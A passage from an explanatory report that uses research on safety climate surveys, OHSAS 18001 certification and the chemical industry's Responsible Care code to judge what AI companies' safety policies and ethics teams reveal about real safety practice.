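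Ali and colleagues found three obstacles. Product managers controlled time and money and worked to launch dates. Companies rewarded staff for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, and the ethics staff had no comparable number to offer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. Kate, who had worked on ethics at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence in a team and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. These methods sometimes worked, depending on the people involved. Ali and colleagues therefore reject the view that ethics teams are only "ethics washing", a show of concern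 put on for outsiders.

Both interview studies are probably incomplete. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies may be under-represented. The interviewees also worked largely on problems such as bias, before companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks. A team that tests whether models can help people develop biological weapons may have more power than they did, especially if its company has promised to act on the results.

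### Safety work and the safety of work

Older industries have a similar gap between what safety staff do and the dangers of the job. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and training records, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. It argues that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. Specialists call paperwork that accumulates without making anyone safer "safety clutter".

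*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of Rae and Provan's theory of safety work, lists the theory's four categories. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, and demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the working environment. The post objects that none of the four includes helping people to deal with risk.

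*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that the safety professionals it studied concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. Their organisations made physical safety work difficult for them, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. The ethics staff described very similar problems, which suggests that these problems are not limited to technology companies.

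Regulators may encourage the imbalance. At *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session held by the Australian workplace safety regulator Comcare, the host asked what evidence regulators rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems. Laws that require AI companies to publish frameworks depend on the same indirect approach.

### One policy from scandal to launch

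This invented example follows the stages that people described in the two interview studies. A company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a newspaper reports that the software ranks women too low. The chief executive appoints a head of responsible AI and asks her for a policy.

She starts by reading what competitors have published. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so she can copy their principles but not the decisions that prevented harm. Companies that learn from one another this way end up with the same blind spots. She adds a checklist and a software toolkit for measuring bias, because engineers are used to both. Her first draft lets reviewers stop a launch. No vice-president will support that, so the final version only has them advise product teams before launch. The company publishes the policy, and the newspaper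 reports it.

Two product teams then use the policy. The first consults her in its first month, and she persuades the engineers to collect better data before they train the model. The second comes to her two weeks before launch with a finished model. The toolkit shows that the model is less accurate for women, and the engineers ask whether they need to reach 80% or 85%. The policy gives no number, and relabelling the data would take money from the product budget. The manager thanks her for the advice and launches on time.

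Both teams have completed the checklist, and the company can truthfully report that it reviewed every product. Only the first team's work resembled physical safety work, because it changed what the company built. Six months later a reorganisation replaces that team's manager, and she has to persuade somebody new.

Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked most closely with teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on those that did not. If that is common, a policy without authority behind it has the most effect on the teams that least need it. Whether the policy is real or only for show may then vary between teams in the same company.

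### What a motive reveals

A company's reason for adopting a policy therefore doesn't reliably show what the policy does. In the invented example, the chief executive wanted to end a scandal, but one product still improved. Outside pressure helped create nearly all the jobs that Metcalf and colleagues studied, yet the people Ali and colleagues interviewed in similar jobs could sometimes change products.

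Good intentions are not enough either. The intern with three bosses was on a team that measured whether slowing down activity on a platform would make it safer. Its members may all have been sincere, but the burden was on them to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

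A sincere company may also follow its policy faithfully and get little from it. Bromley and Powell, organisation theorists whom Ali and colleagues cite, distinguish this problem from ignoring the policy. They expect it where results are hard to measure, as with catastrophic risk. Checking whether staff follow the policy would not reveal the problem.

A company's motive for publishing a policy or building a safety team helps show whom it needs to convince and how much those people can check. If it wants to recruit experienced safety researchers, it has to satisfy people who can talk to its staff before they join and see its decisions afterwards. If it wants to impress the public, a well-written document may be enough. A company worried about lawsuits will keep good records because a court may ask for them, but those records may cover procedure more thoroughly than danger.

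A company that adopted a policy to calm its critics may also stop funding it when they move on, unless by then an employee, a customer or a regulator would notice its absence and could penalise the company.

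## How surveys of safety culture are validated

A safety climate questionnaire draws on what employees have seen at work, but anyone can write one and average the replies. Psychologists therefore try to validate a questionnaire before relying on it, which means checking whether it measures what they want to measure.

Researchers usually start by defining safety culture and writing questions about it. They then check that the answers group as intended, that they are consistent, and that members of the same unit agree. Finally, they compare the scores with an outcome measured separately from the survey. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, followed all these steps at 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Two of the three worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third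 for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry monitors its own performance.

### Writing the questions

The psychologist Dov Zohar defined safety climate as employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues used his definition to judge 29 questionnaires from earlier studies, which ranged from 3 to 69 questions. Four raters checked them for contamination (questions about something other than safety climate) and deficiency (gaps in what they covered). Half of the contaminated questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was. Firefighting is dangerous even in a well-run fire service, so the answer reveals little about how the service treats safety.

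Beus and colleagues expected contamination, meaning questions that measure something other than safety climate, to weaken the link between climate scores and injuries, but in studies of past injuries it strengthened the link. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two things are unrelated and a negative value means one tends to be high where the other is low. Across groups of workers, the correlation between climate scores and past injuries was −0.29, so groups with better scores tended to have had fewer injuries. For questions about the riskiness of the job it was −0.47, though only three small studies had measured this. Dangerous jobs cause injuries however they are managed, so a questionnaire can appear better validated because it measures the danger of the job instead of the safety climate. At an AI company, asking staff how dangerous their research is would mostly distinguish those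 who study biological weapons from those who work on a chatbot's tone.

Morrow and colleagues drafted 110 statements, using published surveys, the NRC's inspection programme, guidance from INPO and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and advice from industry experts. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 or answered that they did not know. One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which comes close to the definition of safety culture. In summer 2010 the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each site. Of these 6,333 people, 48% responded and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

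Morrow and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They split the respondents at random into two halves. In the first half, the answers formed nine themes, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. The researchers then looked for statements that many people could not answer, that fitted poorly with the rest or that repeated others, and cut 50. They tested the nine themes on the second half, because a pattern that arises by chance in one half is unlikely to recur in the other, and judged the fit adequate.

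The themes overlapped heavily, however. Sites' scores for management commitment and decision-making had a correlation of 0.93, so a site that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other. The exception was personal responsibility, which covered statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Respondents gave these an average of 6.54 out of 7, and the scores were unrelated to most measures of the sites' performance. People generally say that they take safety seriously, so a survey of AI researchers would probably be more informative if it asked what their managers did the last time a test result could have delayed a launch.

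### Consistency and agreement

A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results. Researchers often measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who answer one question favourably also answer the others favourably. Alpha was 0.98 for the whole nuclear survey and between 0.77 and 0.96 for the nine themes. A high alpha does not show that the questions are about safety culture, since sixty questions about whether people like their employer could also have a high alpha. Alpha also tends to rise as a questionnaire gets longer.

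Safety culture consists of shared assumptions, so an average is meaningful only if the people behind it roughly agree. A common measure of agreement within a group is

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers).

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If people answered at random on a scale with *A* points, with each point equally likely, the expected variance would be (*A*² − 1)/12. On a five-point scale that is 24/12, or 2. A team whose answers have a variance of 0.5 therefore scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Complete agreement scores 1, and answers as scattered as random ones score 0.

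In a hypothetical AI company, half the staff work in research and rate its safety practices 4.5 out of 5 on average, while the other half work in product and rate them 2.0. The company's average is 3.25, which looks mildly favourable. Each half is 1.25 points from that average, which produces a variance of about 1.56 even if everyone within each half agrees perfectly. The company's r_wg is then about 0.22, and disagreement within the halves would lower it further. The average doesn't describe a shared culture, and anyone who saw only the 3.25 would miss the most important result, that the people who ship the products think badly of the company's safety practices.

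*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), counted averaged answers as a group's climate only if there was evidence of agreement, such as an r_wg of at least 0.70. That rule would exclude the divided company but not a company whose staff all give the same flattering answer. If half the employees of every company in an industry answer 4 and the other half answer 5, each company has an r_wg of 0.875, but all have the same average score, so the survey cannot be used to distinguish them. Validation therefore also requires that average scores differ between units.

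Morrow and colleagues found statistically significant but small differences between sites. Their figures imply that about 6% of the variation in individuals' overall scores was between sites, and the rest was between people at the same site. The site averages were still fairly dependable because so many people contributed to each one. On a measure of how stable an average would be if other employees had answered, where 1 is perfect, the overall score and four of the nine themes passed the usual threshold of 0.70. With only ten respondents per site, the overall score would reach about 0.37. If AI companies are as alike as American nuclear plants, an investor who talks to two or three of a company's employees therefore learns little about how it compares with others. AI companies may well differ more, since nuclear plants share a regulator and much of their training.

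### Comparing the scores with nuclear plants' records

The hardest test is criterion validity, which is how well a measure predicts an independent outcome it should predict. In most industries, researchers use injuries as the outcome. Morrow and colleagues had many more outcomes to choose from, because American nuclear plants send large amounts of data to the NRC and INPO. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. The table shows seven of these measures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that a correlation at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the two were unrelated.

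| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
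| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. For sites' survey scores and how often their reactors shut down unexpectedly in 2010, this is 0.37², or about 14%. The other 86% of the variance in shutdowns would reflect other factors, such as the age of the equipment or luck.

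Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. It is much less clear what the survey predicts, because only three measures had significant correlations in both years: shutdowns, chemical impurities, and inspection findings about how a site identifies and fixes problems. Morrow and colleagues found that all nine themes together accounted for 52% of the variance in allegations in 2010. With nine themes and only 63 sites, some of that fit is bound to be due to chance, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 43%. The adjusted figure for the 2011 inspection findings is zero.

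Some of the outcomes were also less independent of the survey than others. Allegations come from the same workforce that fills in the questionnaire, though through a different channel. Sites where staff reported less of a questioning attitude had more allegations in both years. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people go to the regulator when they lose confidence in their employer's own process for resolving problems. The inspection findings in the table are those that inspectors had linked to broad weaknesses, which the NRC regards as related to safety culture. Their correlation with the survey is therefore partly evidence of convergent validity, the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. Emergency shutdowns are a better test because their occurrence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the culture.

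An earlier review for the NRC had found that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. The 2014 study helped fill that gap, but it could not show that culture caused the results, because the researchers surveyed each site only once and a plant with old equipment might have both more shutdowns and more pessimistic staff. The average site scored 5.61 out of 7, but the researchers point out that nobody has established what score counts as healthy. The scores can therefore help to rank sites but cannot show that any of them is safe enough.

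### Climate and injuries in other industries

Three meta-analyses cover most of the research on climate and injuries up to 2010. For the 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, an organisational psychologist, the table uses the figures that Morrow and colleagues report. The correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which makes them slightly stronger than the raw correlations. Sample sizes in the group rows are numbers of groups, not people.

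| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Studies | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | 25 | not given | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | 6 | not given | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate and accidents or injuries | 6 | not given | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and earlier injuries | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
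| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and later injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals' views of climate and earlier injuries | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

Christian and colleagues drew on 90 studies, but only a few compared injuries with the climate of a whole group. Individuals' own views of the climate had a correlation of only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. One reason may be that most people are not injured in a given year, however careless their employer is, so an individual's record contains little information compared with a group's.

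Beus and colleagues asked whether injuries predict safety climate better than climate predicts injuries. Many earlier studies had surveyed workers and compared their answers with injuries from the preceding months, as though the climate had caused them. But workers may rate their employer lower because a colleague was recently injured, in which case a low score reflects past accidents and does not forecast new ones. At the group level, climate scores had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones, a difference that Beus and colleagues call very small. Clarke had found a stronger correlation with later injuries. Climate and injuries probably influence each other, and these data cannot show which influence is stronger. If injuries do lower climate scores, employees of a company that has never had a serious accident may rate its safety too generously. This concern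 applies to every AI company, because none has had the catastrophes its safety framework describes.

A correlation of −0.24 with later injuries is modest. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, a group with an above-average score would have about a 58% chance of fewer later injuries than the typical group. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.4, meaning that an above-average score would be about 1.4 times as likely in a group with few later injuries as in one with many. Results also varied widely between studies, and in some settings there may be no relationship.

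One theme, workers' views of how committed their managers were to safety, did better. It had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries across ten studies, and this result was much more consistent. Groups that thought well of their organisation's safety procedures went on to have slightly more injuries (a correlation of 0.19), but this comes from four studies of 96 groups and could easily be chance. If larger studies confirmed the contrast, it would suggest that employees' opinions of their managers are more informative than their opinions of the procedures, which are the part that outsiders can read.

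Climate scores predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because new managers or equipment had changed the workplace. If an AI company doubles its staff in a year, its survey results could soon be out of date. Repeating the survey would help, but Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, found that changes in climate scores do not necessarily match changes in workers' behaviour.

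### How the correlations can mislead

Many studies ask the same people about both the safety climate and the outcome. Among the individual-level results that Christian and colleagues pooled, 92% of the measures of safe behaviour, accidents and injuries came from the workers themselves. A worker who is angry with the company may rate its managers badly and also remember more accidents. Temperament could have a similar effect, and *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) includes personality traits among the possible influences on safety climate. Such biases may partly explain why climate scores correlate much more strongly with safe behaviour, at around 0.5, than with injuries. The problem is less serious for group-level results, where 64% of the outcome measures came from records or outside observers.

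People may also be afraid to answer honestly. The nuclear survey included a question about whether staff were afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor, and staff with that fear may not trust a questionnaire either. Slightly more than half of the people invited did not respond, and they may have been more worried than those who did. Fear could inflate scores most in the worst organisations, which would make them look more like good ones and weaken any correlation between scores and accidents. It could also raise r_wg, because frightened employees have a reason to give the same favourable answer. A survey is more believable if an outside body collects the answers, withholds results for teams so small that individuals could be identified, and publishes the response rate for each department.

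Injury records have a similar weakness. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. In a hypothetical case, a careful plant has 10 injuries and records 9, while a careless one has 20 and records 7. The careless plant then has the better record, so a questionnaire that correctly rated the careful plant higher would appear to fail its test. In the same way, an AI company that logs every near miss could look worse than one that logs none.

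The last difficulty is that researchers study cuts, falls and brief shutdowns because these are common enough to count, and the results may not hold for rare disasters. In the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled, group climate correlated at −0.26 with later injuries when the count included minor ones. The correlation was only −0.08 for injuries serious enough that American employers must report them, though just two small studies had tested this. In the nuclear survey, the score did not correlate significantly with injuries to workers in either year but did with reactor shutdowns, so a site that prevents falls well may not control its reactor equally well.

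Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied process safety incidents, such as leaks and fires, among workers in the chemical industry. These incidents are closer to the events that cause disasters, but they are still precursors. None of the nuclear sites had a meltdown during the study, so researchers could not test the survey against one. An inquiry after a disaster may find a culture very different from the one a survey reported.

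### What a survey of AI companies would need

An AI company could follow the same steps as the nuclear researchers. It would need to ask product staff as well as safety staff how managers behave when safety and schedule conflict. It would also need outcomes that the respondents did not supply. These could again be precursors, but ones that can be counted, such as how often the company released a model before finishing its planned tests, how long it took to fix a reported security flaw, and how many incidents outsiders discovered first.

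Comparing companies would be harder because there are so few. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant. With the twelve companies that had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, it would have to reach about 0.58, which is stronger than any of the meta-analyses' correlations between overall climate scores and injuries. Offshore oil researchers have already had this problem. Morrow and colleagues report that when Mearns and others compared climate scores with accident rates on 13 oil and gas installations in 2003, the correlations were in the expected direction but none was significant.

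A large AI company could get around the shortage by comparing its own teams. Zohar (2000) compared 53 work groups at a metal-processing company and found that climate scores predicted minor injuries over the following five months. If an AI company's low-scoring teams later skipped more tests, its managers would have good reason to trust the questionnaire and would know which teams to examine first. Outsiders would still not know how the company compared with its rivals unless several companies asked their staff the same questions and let an independent party publish the answers.

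## Formal programmes compared with injuries, violations and employees' reports

Surveys collect answers from people inside a company, but outsiders often know only that the company has a formal safety programme. To find out how much having a programme indicates, researchers compare workplaces that have one with similar workplaces that don't. Older industries suit this comparison because they have thousands of workplaces, and governments count their injuries, breaches of safety rules and toxic emissions.

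Much of the evidence concerns two programmes. OHSAS 18001 is an international standard for safety management systems, the formal procedures an organisation uses to find and control hazards. Independent auditors certify organisations that meet it. Responsible Care is a code of conduct the American chemical industry adopted in 1989, and its members did not need an outside auditor until 2005. Workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 are safer on average, but the early members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies.

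### Separating selection from effect

OHSAS 18001 requires an organisation to identify hazards, assess the risks, and set up and measure controls. It does not set a maximum injury rate, so a factory could have all the procedures and still have many injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified workplaces in the United States were safer. They combined 1995–2016 certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

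Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces seek certification (a selection effect) or because certification makes them safer. Viswanathan and colleagues separated these explanations by combining propensity score matching with difference-in-differences. Propensity score matching estimates how likely each workplace was to seek certification, given characteristics such as industry and size, and pairs certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about as likely to seek it. Difference-in-differences then compares how much each group's injury rate changed. The figures below are invented and show injuries per 100 workers a year.

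| Group (invented numbers) | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical uncertified workplaces | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Uncertified workplaces matched to the certified ones | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Certified workplaces | 4.0 | 2.8 | −1.2 |

In this example, certified workplaces end up with 1.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers than typical uncertified ones. Judging by the matched workplaces, the certified ones would have had 3.5 injuries per 100 workers without certification, so selection accounts for 0.9 of the gap. The remaining 0.7 is the estimated effect of certification, a 20% reduction from 3.5.

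Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces, and that certification reduced their number by an estimated 20%. Cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties fell by 24%. In BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022), Toffel explains that the researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared several years of records before and after certification. BSI, which sells certification, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

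The estimate of 20% depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had been certified. If a new manager both applied for certification and replaced dangerous machines, the effect of replacing the machines would be counted as an effect of certification. This possible error matters to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, but much less to a customer choosing a supplier, because the certified factory is safer either way.

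Even for the customer, a 20% difference in averages is a weak guide to any single workplace. Suppose about two thirds of similar workplaces have injury rates between half and twice the median, and the rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A certified workplace would then have a lower rate than a randomly chosen uncertified one about 59% of the time. Selection would raise that figure somewhat.

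The study measured injuries, so it bears on culture only indirectly. An auditor may get a factory to fit guards to its machines while its managers remain as keen on output as before. The selection effect is more suggestive, because a workplace that was safe before it applied may have had managers who cared about safety. But some companies apply because their customers ask them to. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports that Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors have asked suppliers to get safety certification.

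### Violations at American manufacturers

Lo and colleagues measured safety by violations of safety rules instead of injuries, using the number that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recorded for every 10,000 employees. They searched for certificates among 8,477 manufacturers that had been listed on US stock exchanges and found 374 with at least one. They excluded those with no certification date or no financial data for the period, which left 211 that had first obtained a certificate between 1999 and 2011.

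Preparing for certification takes 6 to 18 months, so Lo and colleagues started their comparison two years before each certificate. At that point, the companies had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, about a seventh of their industries' average of 0.641. But their rate did not differ significantly from that of companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Much of their apparent advantage may therefore come from being large and profitable, which an outsider could learn from their annual accounts.

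Over the two years up to certification, the companies' safety records improved significantly more than those of the comparison companies. There was no such difference in the year before preparations began. Sales growth increased mainly in the year after certification, when the median company's growth rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to its comparison group. This sequence suggests that companies changed their practices to pass the audit and that customers then bought more from them because they were certified.

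Lo and colleagues conclude from the improvement that certification is not purely ceremonial. That is too strong, because the average could improve even if some companies changed nothing. Their violation counts also depend on how often inspectors visit, so a company with few visits will look safe. And the researchers counted a company as certified if it had a single certificate, which might cover one factory out of twenty, but counted violations across the whole company.

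The gains in safety were larger at companies that spent more on research or employed more people relative to their assets. This finding does not transfer easily to AI developers, although they also spend heavily on research. Lo and colleagues used research spending as a sign of complicated production lines, where a mistake can injure the person operating the machine. An AI developer's most serious hazards are different, and its mistakes may harm people who have never had contact with the company.

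### Where certification made little difference

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) compared three certified and three uncertified companies in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009 and found no overall effect of certification. Injuries fell significantly at only one certified company, from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards, and the rate there had already been falling for two years before the company was certified. At one of the uncertified companies, injuries fell from 11.7 per 100 employees in 2000 to 1.0 in 2009.

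These results do not contradict the American estimate, because six companies are too few to detect a 20% reduction. The smallest certified company averaged about seven injuries a year, but its annual total ranged from 1 to 15. A 20% fall would have prevented one or two injuries a year, a change indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Ghahramani and Summala also warn that departments may have failed to report some injuries, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification. If so, recorded injuries could fall after certification even if actual injuries did not.

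A much larger study in Ontario also had mixed results. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms for 48 months after they joined a programme run by the province's workplace insurance board, and compared them with similar firms that had not joined. It found limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries that led to time off work fell by 19% more at participating manufacturers than at comparable ones, close to the American figure. Larger firms had a relative reduction of 8%, while smaller firms, construction companies and healthcare providers had no apparent reduction.

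When a sample is divided into many groups, some will show an effect by chance, so the result for manufacturers needs confirmation. The Ontario study also found a 9% reduction among firms that had progressed through the programme. This could mean that doing the work matters more than signing up, but it could equally mean that well-run firms both make progress and have fewer injuries. Enrolment alone does not show whether a firm has progressed, just as publishing a framework does not show whether an AI company follows it.

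### What certified workplaces report about themselves

Injury records do not show how people at a workplace treat safety from day to day, so some researchers use surveys. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* used a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces in all sectors. Certified workplaces reported more effort than uncertified ones in both their procedures and the content of their safety work.

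The sample is broad, but the workplaces described their own efforts at a single point in time. Preparing for regular audits teaches certified workplaces what good safety practice is supposed to look like, which may influence how they describe themselves. The survey also cannot show whether they made the same effort before they were certified. It therefore shows only that certified workplaces tend to report more effort.

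Researchers could test more directly whether an artifact indicates culture by asking ordinary employees the same questions at workplaces with and without it. A certificate and a published value such as "safety comes first" might have very different likelihood ratios, because a company can adopt the slogan without being audited.

### A code without outside checks

The chemical industry wrote its Responsible Care code when its reputation was poor. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), made the code a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that they arise in industries that the public and government consider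 unsafe or do not trust.

The code contained over 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. Chief executives signed the annual self-assessment. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000.

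Campaigners found that many members did not even keep the promise to share information. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% of the facilities responded, and 17% of those, or about one in ten of those called, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information. By then the association had introduced reviews by other chemical companies, but these did not check whether a facility complied with regulations. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) describe both surveys in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

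King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the government. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. To avoid penalising big factories, they calculated the emissions expected from a facility of a given size in its branch of the industry in each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure.

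Companies that were dirtier than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Members were also larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. As a sign of a clean company, membership therefore had a likelihood ratio below 1, and an outsider who relied on it would have judged companies less accurately than one who ignored it.

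King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to gain from joining. They could learn basic techniques from other members, and membership gave them some protection in lawsuits over accidents, because they could say they had followed accepted practice. The code also made companies look alike from outside. Without it, companies would have responded to public anger in different ways, and critics could have learned something from the differences.

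Alternatively, members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox acknowledge that more careful reporting could have had this effect.

### Did membership reduce pollution?

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Faster improvement would have supported the programme, even if members had started out dirtier. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself before and after joining. But membership grew only from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, so there were few changes of status to analyse. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm and more confident that it had not helped.

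Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention towards companies outside it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and dealt with selection differently, using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a company joins a programme but has no other connection with the outcome. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated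 to conditions in Louisiana. Researchers can use plants like this to estimate the effect of joining.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out nearly four years of normal progress. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, which used somewhat fewer plants, members' pollution relative to output did not change on average, although it rose by 7–9% in several versions of the analysis. According to a footnote in that draft, pollution relative to output had fallen faster among members than non-members before any adjustment, by 11.8% a year against 2.6%.

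Membership therefore appears to have increased pollution under some adjustments for the kinds of companies that joined, but not under others. None of these adjusted comparisons showed that joining reduced the average plant's pollution, although reducing pollution was one of the programme's promises.

### Did membership reduce accidents?

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. They counted only accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

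Member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants before any adjustment, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The favourable estimate depends on the argument that member plants would have had far more accidents without the programme. The economists used the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as their instrumental variable. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share gave up less by joining. The economists argue that chimney filters have little to do with the guards and pressure controls that prevent accidents.

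There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The model implies that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times non-members' actual rate. Its figure for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code is 6.70, which is impossible because these are a subset of all accidents. Both estimates come from only 304 accidents and are significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

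When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched similar plants instead, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 29% given the members' actual accident rate. This estimate is more believable, though matching cannot account for unrecorded differences between the plants.

Some reduction in accidents would be consistent with the findings on pollution, because companies have different incentives to address the two problems. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and that the code encouraged them to do so through the chief executive's signature, internal audits and pressure from other executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and mostly benefits people outside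 the company. The law did not restrict some of the pollutants, so a company could keep releasing them without penalty.

### What changed when auditors arrived

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had answered Lenox's criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification". From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Researchers can test the effect of this change by comparing members with non-members before and after the audits began.

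Li and colleagues found that the audits had no significant effect on accidents. They reached the same conclusion with a smaller sample in the peer-reviewed version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They also found that membership itself had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme may have prevented accidents only in its early years, or that other companies may have caught up. The earlier estimate may also have been too high.

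Pollution appears to have responded differently. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied pollution at 821 plants. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, cite an earlier version as evidence that members cut pollution more than non-members after certification became compulsory.

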